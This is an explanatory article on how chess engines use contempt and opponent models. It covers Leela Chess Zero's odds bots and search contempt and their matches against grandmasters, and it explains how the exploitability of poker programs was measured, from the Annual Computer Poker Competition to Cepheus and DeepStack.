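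This is a very simple opponent model. It uses the opponent's rating but, unlike Jansen's program for the queen-against-rook endgame, does not try to predict which moves the opponent will miss. The search is as strong as before, so Leela's evaluation may be based on a defence that no player of that rating would see. Contempt also does not change the part of the network that suggests which moves to examine, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions to give unusual moves a chance to emerge.

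### Choosing what the score should mean

Leela's developers separate two questions that the dispute over Stockfish had mixed together: which move to choose, and what score to show.

Leela's objectivity setting affects only the displayed score. At 0, the score includes contempt and estimates the result between these two players. At 1, the score is meant to exclude the effect of contempt and show how good the position is in itself, although contempt still influences the search. The developers suggest 0 for commentary on a game between players of known strength and 1 for preparing openings.

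Attenuation affects the engine's moves by scaling the rating difference. At 0.5, a difference of 400 has the effect of 200. The developers describe this value as a compromise between "realistic" and "objective" evaluation, and warn that higher values gradually lead to overplaying. Users can raise contempt to get the best result against a particular opponent, or lower it or turn it off to get sound moves.

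The team has made this choice in tournament play. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends with a 100-game match between the two best engines. According to Leela Chess Zero's record of its tournament settings, the team set contempt to zero for this match in Season 24, against Stockfish, and in the next two seasons. Leela lost all three matches, 48–52, 48–52 and 43–57, but no version with contempt played the same matches for comparison.

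### When contempt lost the game

Early in 2023, before the official release, Leela's developers entered a version with the new contempt in a TCEC tournament that included many weaker engines. Leela had just beaten Stockfish to win the TCEC Cup. In the tournament's first round, against the much weaker engine Cheese, it gave away a piece and a pawn for nothing. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 24 kicks off with Lc0 winning the Cup* reports that Cheese won easily. Leela won the other game to tie the match, but the same fault appeared in the next round against Drofa. The half-points it dropped in these two matches helped keep it from winning the tournament, and it finished third, one point behind Stockfish.

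Plutie (2023) explained the cause in *Cheese*, a forum thread about the game. Leela's rating was 660 points higher than Cheese's, and attenuation reduced this difference to 60%, or about 400. That was still enough for Leela to estimate its winning chances at 80% from the game's opening position. It made the same estimate after several unsound sacrifices, so giving away pieces did not appear to reduce its chances. A possible explanation from the formula is that a sacrifice lowers μ but may also make the position sharper, and the extra contempt in a sharp position can then offset the drop.

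The developers responded by capping the rating difference at 420. In the same thread, the chess programmer H. G. Muller argued that the fault was more basic. He said contempt should keep the game complicated when it is not yet won, but should never encourage an engine to give away material, because a larger advantage is better than a smaller one against any given opponent. He also thought the team should have tuned the setting for its strongest rival rather than the average entrant, since a leading engine would beat the weak ones anyway.

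His rule would have prevented the loss to Cheese, but it would also rule out some sacrifices that improve a player's chances against a fallible opponent. Contempt can help a player find such sacrifices.

### Matthew Sadler's opening preparation

In opening preparation, a person can check an engine's gamble before using it. In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, the English grandmaster Sadler (2024) describes trying to find new ideas for White against an imaginary opponent rated 400 points lower. Sadler started from a standard position in the Slav Defence. After a long search, Leela recommended 1.d4 d5 2.c4 c6 3.Nc3 Nf6 4.Nf3 e6 5.g4, which offers Black a pawn for uncertain attacking chances.

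Sadler had Stockfish and Komodo play out several continuations, with mixed results. Neither engine was using Leela's contempt, so both treated White's pawn sacrifice as a problem and played to restore equality. Sadler then played Black against Leela, which used the settings that had produced the sacrifice. Leela won all three games, in 23, 22 and 27 moves. It kept the position complicated and played quiet preparatory moves where Sadler expected an immediate attack.

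Leela's games against Sadler show how a strong player could use 5.g4 to create difficult problems, which is what a grandmaster preparing for a weaker opponent needs to know. They do not show that the move is good, because Leela would probably have beaten Sadler from an ordinary opening too. Sadler called the line "risky and objectively dubious".

The results also depend heavily on the settings. Sadler wrote in an accompanying guide that he had set contempt to 400 and attenuation to 0.5, intending the full 400-point difference. Those settings should have produced only 200, but a bug doubled contempt for players rated below 2800, which restored the 400 he intended. Leela's developers told him that 400 was already pushing the feature to its limit. When one reader lowered White's rating from 2700 to 1800 or 2200, Leela began moving its king up the board on move 5. Sadler replied that very low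 ratings could cause problems and that a coming release should fix some of them. A player facing a stronger opponent can enter a negative value, such as −400, to look for solid lines.

### Contempt in current engines

In 2021, Nicolet advised people who still wanted contempt to download a Stockfish version from July 2020, the last one tuned for the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish 16.1 removed that evaluation entirely in 2024, which took the engine further from its old contempt setting.

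Leela still has a contempt setting. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* records that version 0.31 brought its rating model closer to human ratings and fixed a bug that had made contempt too weak with some networks. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* shows that users can now set a separate contempt value for each named opponent, which would have helped against the engine Cheese. If they don't set one, Leela uses the rating advantage supplied by the chess program running the game.

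Obsidian, another engine, has a similar pair of options, one for general contempt and one for particular opponents (peter, 2026, *Obsidian ContemptOverrides*). Leela's developers have since developed the idea further for games in which the engine starts without a piece, and their work inspired the method in *Search-contempt* (2025).

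## Leela's chess bots that start without a piece

Piece odds are a handicap in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. In 2023 an amateur chess player used them to test the intuition that a far more intelligent opponent always wins. The player, rated about 1100 by a rough conversion from online ratings, faced Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of about 3550. In a game without odds, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of less than one in a million. Stockfish played at Lichess's highest level, taking one second per move.

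| Missing from Stockfish's side | The amateur's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Both bishops | Wins in about half the games |
| Rook | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games |
| Knight | No wins |

The amateur tried to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. With an extra queen, the amateur started with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would raise the advantage to 50%, at 27 points against 18, and leave Stockfish with few pieces for setting traps. An extra rook was much harder to use, because a rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the material.

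### Why Stockfish wasted its chances

Readers of the experiment objected that Stockfish is badly suited to this task. It chooses moves as if the opponent will find the best reply, so it won't set a trap that a perfect player would avoid, even against someone who would probably fall into it. One reader had noticed a similar fault in lost endgames, where Stockfish's king often runs too far away to help the defence. This delays checkmate as long as possible but makes the win easier for a person. Stockfish's developers had also tuned it for games that start with all the pieces, so a missing queen put it in unfamiliar positions from the first move.

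Exploitability doesn't help a bot choose a move when it starts without its queen. The position is almost certainly lost against perfect play, so its minimax value is 0. No strategy can score less than 0, so every strategy has zero exploitability, including resigning on the first move. Good and bad players of these positions differ only in average-case strength.

Human experts already knew how to play such games. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton had reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn at the start of every game. He complicated the position, refused exchanges and relied on his opponents running short of time. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, had reached 2500 in a similar series.

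Several readers therefore predicted that an engine designed to exploit human mistakes would do far better than Stockfish. One suggested training a model on online games to predict a person's next move from their rating. When looking ahead, the engine would then use the model's predictions instead of assuming that its opponent replies perfectly.

### Networks trained against imitations of people

The developers of Leela's odds bots, which anyone can play on Lichess, confirmed the prediction. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they started with a simpler method, using ordinary Leela with its contempt setting for the first year.

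Contempt worked well for small handicaps. In a month of online games that Sadler looked at, the bot played without one of its knights and scored about 92% against opponents with an average rating of 2389. In odds chess, he wrote, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves. The side with fewer pieces may even have to sacrifice more pawns to get winning chances.

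The bots' play quickly got worse with larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the network seemed to evaluate some positions as if its missing bishops were still on the board, and that it neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence caused.

The developers then trained networks for odds games. They start with a strong Leela network and train it further on games in which Leela plays a piece down against a network that imitates people. The first imitators included versions of Maia, which learned from human games to predict the moves of people of a given strength. Kaufman says each odds network needs 100,000 to 500,000 games, and that starting from scratch would take millions.

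The two sides never swap colours during training. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the games, explained in the same thread that the network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. When the bot looks ahead, it predicts human replies and can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

The odds bots are therefore approximate best responses to imitations of human play. Their results against real people give some idea of how exploitable strong human players are.

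*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes an early test of the new network, an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The network won 14 of the 18 games, drew two and lost two, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. The best previous record at this handicap and speed belonged to the engine Komodo Dragon, which had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters.

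The new network made contempt unnecessary and found reasonable moves after searching fewer positions. It also made much larger handicaps practical, up to starting without the queen and both rooks. The Leela Chess Zero project roughly estimates that each point of missing material lowers the bot's performance by about 70 Elo points, and that playing Black instead of White lowers it by about 100.

### Search contempt

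The networks still used Leela's ordinary search, and past a certain point, more search time made the bots play worse. Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher, solved much of this problem with a method called search contempt. The developers added it to the bots in February 2025, and Joshi's paper, *Search-contempt*, followed in April.

Leela's ordinary search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move along the path. At each step, it follows the move with the highest value of

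Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value for the side whose turn it is. P is the probability that the network gave the move before any search, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those visits that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term leads the search to try promising moves that it has rarely tried. As visits accumulate, Q matters more, and the visits concentrate on the moves that work best for the side making them. The search therefore comes closer to assuming perfect play by both sides.

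Search contempt changes what happens at the opponent's moves:

1. When it is the bot's turn, the search uses the ordinary rule throughout.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, the search uses the ordinary rule until the position has had a set number of visits.
3. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received.
4. On every later visit, it picks a reply at random according to those shares, even if it has since discovered that one reply is much better than the others.

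Suppose the bot is considering a trap and the limit is ten visits. When the search reaches the limit, six visits have gone to a natural capture, three to a retreat and one to a strange king move. Deeper search then shows that the bot's expected score is 0.9 after the capture, 0.5 after the retreat and only 0.1 after the king move. Ordinary search would send more and more visits to the king move, and its estimate for the trap would fall towards 0.1. Search contempt keeps the original shares, so its estimate settles at

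0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70

If a quiet alternative has an expected score of 0.3, ordinary search would choose it and search contempt would set the trap.

The limit controls how strong the simulated opponent is. A low limit simulates an opponent who sees only what a brief search reveals, and an infinite limit restores ordinary search. With an odds network, the brief search also draws on what the network has learned about human replies.

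Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

When the ordinary version searches more positions, it finds better moves for itself but also better replies for its opponent. The first effect is larger up to about 800 positions. By 20,000, the search has found answers to many of the traps that a real opponent would fall into, so the bot stops setting them and plays more like a normal engine. Search contempt lets the bot search more positions without making the imagined opponent any better.

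The best amount of ordinary search was about 800 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. One likely reason is that smaller handicaps attract stronger opponents, who spot more of the traps.

The paper doesn't identify the fixed opponent or give the number of games, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. But results against people support the main finding. Joshi reports that search contempt gained the bots about 150 Elo points against humans online. The improvement at 800 positions in the table is similar, at about 160 points, if the percentages are treated as expected scores.

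A low limit can also cause blunders, because the bot may give too little weight to a strong reply. The developers later divided the visits between ordinary search, which catches most of these blunders, and sampling from the frozen shares. They also let the bot search more positions once it is no longer theoretically lost, because sound play then matters again. But McGowan wrote in December 2025 that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks.

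### Matches against grandmasters

Nakamura played three matches against the bots in 2025. He drew the first, which was played at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two for the whole game. The other two were blitz matches, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move.

At knight odds, Nakamura won the first game but lost the match to Leela 14–2, with one win, two draws and 13 losses. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, points out that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games against the same version without a win. Kaufman also thought that the score slightly exaggerated the gap. Nakamura had intended to play three games but kept going in search of a second win, so he resigned some bad positions instead of fighting for a draw.

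Hikaru Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost that match by 9½ to 4½, despite also having the first move in eight of the 14 games. A forum member who watched noted his frustration at the bot's refusal to exchange pieces. The amateur had beaten Stockfish by making such exchanges. Kaufman explained that it is better to be behind in material by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, although both are one-point differences.

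Blitz favours the bots because people make more mistakes when they are short of time. An event at the Jerusalem chess club on November 29, 2025 was a better test of the effect of thinking time. Nineteen players faced the bots in classical chess, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and the organisers offered prize money for wins and draws. The bots still moved at blitz speed, and the one giving rook odds played up to 12 games at once.

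Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results of the 31 games at rook odds. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which gives it a performance rating of 2321. Most of these players were between 12 and 23 years old and may have been stronger than their ratings suggested, in which case 2321 understates Leela's performance.

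| Rook-odds games | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz against the world's top 50 | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Classical, Jerusalem | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The performance ratings differ by almost 600 points. Kaufman, who wrote the account, would normally expect the extra time to be worth about 500. The two groups of opponents were very different, though, so the difference is only a rough estimate of how much extra time helps a person who starts a rook ahead.

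The five players who beat Leela simplified into winning endgames. Kaufman also checked the accuracy scores that Lichess calculates using Stockfish. Everyone who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, while some players lost with 90 to 92%. Players rarely lost because of obvious blunders. Usually the position stayed so complicated that they eventually overlooked something or ran short of time.

Leela did better against the stronger half of the field, with a performance rating of 2417 in 17 games against players rated above about 2150. The bot's settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given handicap. So when the opening goes badly, Leela will repeat moves for a draw, even against a weaker player it would probably outplay later. Weaker players tended to accept these draws, while stronger ones played on.

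Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, a player would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. He concludes that an extra rook is worth only about 4 points at the start of the game, compared with 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop and 8 for a queen. This may help explain why the amateur found two extra bishops so much more useful than an extra rook against Stockfish.

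### The queen-for-knight challenge

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against LeelaQueenForKnight. This bot starts without its queen, and its opponent starts without a knight. The bot had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds.

The challenge began with three minutes per player and no added time. After 300 games Leela had scored over 86%, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one of these players finished ahead of Leela. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won 20 to 14 after losing on his first day. The next-best player, Felix Xie, lost 32 to 25, and nobody else scored much more than 30%.

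Leela often closed the position so that its opponent could not make progress without giving back material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, which is why one extra second per move helped so much. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, expects the bots to perform several hundred Elo points worse in long games. He chose blitz partly because strong players are reluctant to play long games for small prizes and because cheating with an engine is harder to detect in slow games.

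Kaufman opened a second challenge on March 21, in which Leela played without its two knights. The same prize would go to the first player to finish ahead with at least ten wins. He expected that only an elite grandmaster or someone equally strong at blitz could win. One candidate was Kacper Drozdowski, an international master who had scored only 8 points out of 30 in the queen-for-knight challenge at its original speed. A few days before the new challenge opened, Drozdowski had convincingly beaten the two-knights bot in test games with an extra second per move.

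### How far to trust the online results

By December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. These games provide far more data than the organised matches, but players choose when to play, which handicap to take and when to stop.

Gillen, in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, graphed Leela's results by handicap, time limit and the human player's rating. He suspected that the data made the bot look stronger than it is, and guessed that ratings estimated from these games were too high by a couple of hundred points. People who start winning consistently may stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing continue. Leela also moves quickly, and its opponents may copy its pace and play worse than they would against a person. A reader added that people resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available.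 One user who had played more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in the data.

Players' results also improve with practice. David Paravyan, a strong grandmaster, needed well over a hundred blitz games to get his first win at knight odds, then won several more. Xiong said that his many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him win the prize. One of Gillen's readers, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first few games at queen odds but finished above 50% after about 70 games.

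Pablo Restrepo, a weaker player who had played thousands of games against the queen-odds bot, found a way to draw at rook odds. He posted three of his games in the thread about Nakamura's last match. In each, he set up the same chain of pawns and then moved one piece back and forth, a knight in the first game and his king in the other two, and Leela never broke through. In a series of 14 games, he drew five and lost nine. A perfect player with an extra rook would have won all 14, but Restrepo still kept a much stronger opponent from winning five of them.

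Each version of the bot uses a fixed model of how people play, based on many players combined, so only the human learns from one game to the next. Gillen suggests that the bot could do better by using a particular opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes.

### Results against other engines

The odds bots also do well against opponents that are not human, but their advantage over normal engines depends on how the opponent plays. In developers' tests against networks that imitate people, Kaufman found that the bots were far better at odds play than any normal engine. He expected a smaller advantage against traditional engines. According to a post in *I wonder what is the CCRL rating of the leela odd bots*, the bots likewise do less well giving odds to engines than to people of the same strength in ordinary chess, but still better than Stockfish, Komodo or ordinary Leela would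 with the same handicap. Some of what the bots have learned, such as avoiding exchanges when behind, is therefore useful against many opponents, and some of it works mainly against people.

Kaufman expects the knight-odds network to beat any human in practically every game from the normal starting position. Stockfish, however, would almost certainly beat the odds bots. It beat ordinary Leela in a match in April 2025 (The Spectator, *Man and machine*, 2025), and the bots play somewhat less soundly than ordinary Leela in order to exploit people better.

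Joshi's experiments with ordinary chess show how search contempt can lead to losing moves. When Leela played itself with ordinary search, nearly all the games were draws. When both sides used search contempt with a limit of five visits, only about half were. In one of these games, ordinary search would have kept a level position level with a quiet rook move. Search contempt chose a pawn advance instead, because a brief search rated the resulting position as slightly favourable. A deeper search found that the position was losing, at −0.82 on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. An opponent who judged the position as badly as the network did might have made a mistake, but Stockfish would probably have won.

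## Poker programs that won tournaments and their measured worst-case losses

Researchers have calculated the exact exploitability of programs that play one popular form of poker, which nobody can do for a strong chess bot. These programs also played each other in yearly tournaments, so both measures exist for the same players.

In two-player Texas hold'em, one player puts a big blind into the pot and the other puts in a small blind, which is half as large. Each player gets two private cards. They take turns to fold (give up the pot), call (match the other player's bet) or raise (bet more). The dealer then turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting each time. If nobody has folded, the pot goes to the player with the best five-card hand made from their own two cards and the shared ones. In limit hold'em the size of every bet is fixed, while in no-limit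 hold'em players can bet as many of their remaining chips as they like. The players swap seats after every hand.

Researchers give results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g. A player who always folds loses the small blind on half the hands and the big blind on the other half, an average of 750 mbb/g. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/g, according to Johanson, Waugh and colleagues in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

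Predictable play is costly in poker because the cards are hidden. If a player raises only with good hands, the opponent can fold to every raise. An equilibrium strategy avoids this by also raising with some weaker hands, and most of the leading teams tried to approximate one. Tournaments showed how much their programs won, but researchers needed to know a program's exploitability to tell how close it had come to an equilibrium.

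### Total winnings and elimination

The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with five teams. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that it had two separate tournaments that year. The competition ended in 2018. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) explain in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that its limits on computing power no longer suited the newest programs.

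The competition chose its winners in two ways, much like the two formats Billings had planned for rock-paper-scissors. Under the total bankroll rule, a program's score was its average winnings against the whole field. The instant run-off rule eliminated the weakest programs in turn. At first the run-off ranked programs by matches won and lost (*2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008)), but by 2010 it also used the number of chips.

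Suppose program A wins 10 mbb/g from B and 100 from C, while B wins 300 from C. B averages 145 to A's 55, so B wins on total bankroll. Under instant run-off, C drops out first and A then beats B.

The total-bankroll and run-off rules produced different winners in 2010 in both limit and no-limit hold'em, according to results from the University of Alberta's poker research group (CPRG, 2010). In the limit game, PULPO won on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the run-off, and neither made the top three under the other rule. In the no-limit game, Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian4 won on total bankroll and Alberta's Hyperborean won the run-off. Each of these two teams came third under the other rule with a separate version of its program.

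Hyperborean won every match in the 2012 no-limit event and won the run-off, but Little.Rock beat it on total bankroll by winning more chips from the weaker entries. According to Alberta's account in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, Hyperborean's designers had not built it to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

Luck also made close rankings unreliable. Waugh (2016) withdrew that year's no-limit run-off results in *ACPC 2016* because the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards. In 2017 the organisers were only about 65% confident that the top two programs by total bankroll were in the right order (*2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*).

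### How to calculate an exact best response

Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states. The standard way to find a best response visits each state once, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues reduced the computation to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72 processors.

Their method works backwards from the end of the game. For every hand the best responder could hold, it chooses the action that wins the most against the program's fixed strategy. Four changes made this fast enough:

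1. **Follow only public events.** The calculation moves through the possible bets and shared cards, keeping track of how likely the program is to have reached each point with each of its possible hands (up to 1,326). The program can't see the responder's cards, so these probabilities are the same whichever hand the responder holds. The calculation looks them up once instead of up to 1,326 times, which made it roughly 110 times faster.
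2. **Sort the hands at the end.** Comparing every possible hand with every other takes more than a million comparisons for each set of shared cards. If the hands are in order of strength, the calculation can instead keep running totals of how likely the program is to hold something weaker or stronger. It then corrects for hands that would use the same card twice. This step became 7.7 times faster.
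3. **Treat equivalent suits as one.** Before any shared cards appear, for example, a pair of hearts is worth the same as a matching pair of spades. Merging such cases made the game 21.5 times smaller.
4. **Divide the work.** After the first round of betting, the game splits into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve, in about four and a half minutes each.

None of these changes involves an approximation, so the result is the exact exploitability.

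### The 2010 and 2012 competitions by both measures

Johanson and colleagues applied the method to seven programs from the 2010 limit competition, with help from their programmers. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) later added more of the match results. All figures in the table are in mbb/g, and the match results have margins of error of 2 to 6.

| Program | Place in 2010 | Result against Rockhopper | Result against PULPO | Exploitability |
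|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (run-off version) | 3rd in run-off | −3 | +2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | 2nd on total bankroll | −1 | +9 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 2nd in run-off | −7 | +1 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 1st in run-off | – | +7 | 300 |
| GS6 | Outside the top three | −37 | −32 | 318 |
| PULPO | 1st on total bankroll | −9 | – | 399 |
| Littlerock | Outside the top three | −77 | −125 | 422 |

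Neither winner had low exploitability. Rockhopper narrowly beat the run-off version of Hyperborean, although a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from Hyperborean. PULPO was the second most exploitable of the seven programs. It never randomises and, unlike the others, was not designed to approximate an equilibrium. Its design gave up protection against a perfect opponent to win more from weak ones.

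Littlerock, however, did poorly on both measures. It lost heavily to both winners and had the highest exploitability. In 2012, Slumbot did best on both measures. It won under both rules and was the least exploitable of the four programs that Johanson measured, at 91 mbb/g.

All of these programs are much harder to exploit than simple ones. A program that always calls has an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/g, and one that always raises has an exploitability of 3,698 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues doubt that any opponent could win 135 mbb/g from Hyperborean without knowing its whole strategy in advance.

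### From grouped hands to Cepheus

Most of the programs played from a solution to a simplified game that groups similar hands and treats each group as one hand. A common way to find that solution was counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that plays both sides repeatedly and makes an action more likely if it would have done better than the ones chosen. The average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game.

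Exact measurements let researchers check how well this worked in the real game. Alberta's programs became steadily less exploitable over four years as their groups became finer. But running the algorithm for longer could make a program more exploitable. Its exploitability in the full game fell at first, then slowly rose, even though the strategy was still getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

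Johanson describes a later method that trains the program against an opponent that can tell all the hands apart and always plays a best response. With the same groups of hands, this reduced exploitability from 104 to 37 mbb/g, but the resulting strategies tended to do worse in direct matches. When the program could distinguish more hands than its training opponent, it usually became more exploitable but won more from weaker players.

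The researchers were aiming for a worst-case loss of 1 mbb/g. In 2012 they tried a much larger set of hand groups, which needed about two terabytes of memory, and reached 26.6 mbb/g. Johanson concluded that grouping hands would not be enough at any size they could manage.

Cepheus, which the group completed in 2015, reached the target by solving the game without approximate groups. Its exploitability is below 1 mbb/g, so even a perfect opponent would win less than one big blind per thousand hands on average. The calculation used a faster version of the algorithm and ran for three months. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that it took more than 900 processor-years and produced an 11-terabyte strategy.

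Cepheus is close to the best possible player when measured by worst-case loss. But it doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a program built to exploit weak players could win more from them.

### Local best response, step by step

No-limit hold'em is far too large for an exact calculation because players can choose from thousands of bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling's method, local best response, instead uses a simple opponent that has full access to a program's strategy and looks only one action ahead.

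The opponent plays ordinary hands against the program as follows:

1. It starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely, leaving out those that contain its own cards.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the program would take that action with it. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning if nobody bets again, averaging over all the shared cards that could still come.
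4. It uses this to estimate the value of calling and of several sizes of raise.
5. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

Suppose the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets 90% of the time with the strong hand and 30% of the time with the weak one. After a bet, the probability that it has the strong hand rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

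For step 4, let P be the size of the pot and k the amount needed to call. If w is the chance of winning,

value of calling = w × P − (1 − w) × k

A raise of a may also make the program fold. Let f be the chance of that, and w′ the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Then

value of raising = f × P + (1 − f) × [ w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (k + a) ]

For example, take a pot of 6 big blinds with nothing to call, and a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 big blinds. If a bet of 6 would make the program fold 75% of the time, and the chance of winning against the remaining hands is 10%, betting is worth

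0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 6) = 3.45

The opponent therefore bets, mostly because it knows how often the program will fold.

Its average winnings over many hands are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

### Tournament programs lost more than by always folding

Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 run-off. They also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all of its chips. The table shows how much each program lost, in mbb/g, when the opponent could use different bet sizes. A negative number means the program won.

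| Program | No bets, only calls and folds | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program with ungrouped hands | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

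At their worst, all five programs lost more than the 750 mbb/g they would have lost by folding every hand. The four that group similar hands lost more than 3,000 mbb/g. In the competition, Slumbot lost only 12 mbb/g to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, and no match among the top three had a margin above 24 mbb/g.

Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 lost less in the worst case. Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because its designers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

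Most of the losses came from grouping hands. The opponent won 2.6 to 4 big blinds per hand using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs were almost certainly designed to handle. The program that did not group hands beat the opponent when both sides used only the two bet sizes in its strategy, but it lost heavily to other bet sizes because it responded to them as if they were one of those two.

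### DeepStack and the limits of a lower bound

DeepStack, a no-limit program from 2017 that beat professional players, did much better. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the local best response opponent could not exploit it under a variety of settings and lost more than 350 mbb/g. DeepStack may be far less exploitable than the older programs, or it may have weaknesses that an opponent looking only one action ahead cannot find.

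Other results show that the second explanation is possible. With the same two bets, the opponent lost 536 mbb/g to the program with ungrouped hands. For that restricted game, Lisý and Bowling could calculate a full best response, which won 90 mbb/g.

A very weak program can also escape part of the damage. Consider a player who always calls, when both players start each hand with 200 big blinds. The best response is to wait for all the shared cards and then bet everything on the better half of its hands. It wins three-quarters of those bets and loses a quarter, so it gains

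½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

The local best response opponent won only 34 because it bet as soon as it was ahead, and it went on to lose some of those hands. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49. Betting too early also explains why it often did worse in the table when it could bet in every round.

Because it looks only one action ahead, the method also missed about a third of the exploitability of a player who acts at random in tests by Timbers and colleagues. They describe the game as no-limit hold'em, but their exact figures fit limit hold'em. Their figure for a player who always calls, which covers both seats, is twice the 1,163 mbb/g that Johanson and colleagues calculated for limit hold'em.

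The opponents that Timbers and colleagues trained don't need rules specific to poker, but they are slow to train. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, training one took 150 seconds, while computing an exact best response took 30 millionths of a second. The trained opponent found 93% of the exploitability of a program that had learned by a standard method and was slightly more exploitable than random play. A near-equilibrium strategy also beat the program, but won only 30% of what a best response would have won, so match results against a strong opponent missed most of the program's weakness.

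### Exact measurements in larger games

Researchers can now calculate exploitability exactly for some fairly large games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released software that does this in under two minutes on an ordinary computer, described in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. The software covers five games with hidden information, none of them poker: a form of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and a small game of Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The largest has about 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

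Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods in 7,000 training runs. Methods designed around game theory failed to beat general-purpose ones such as PPO. In the earlier paper *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, by contrast, PPO was as exploitable as possible in hidden-information Hex. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had run general-purpose methods with unsuitable settings, including ones that did too little to keep play random. Their results support this, although they tried only one method from each game-theoretic family and stopped every run after ten million steps.

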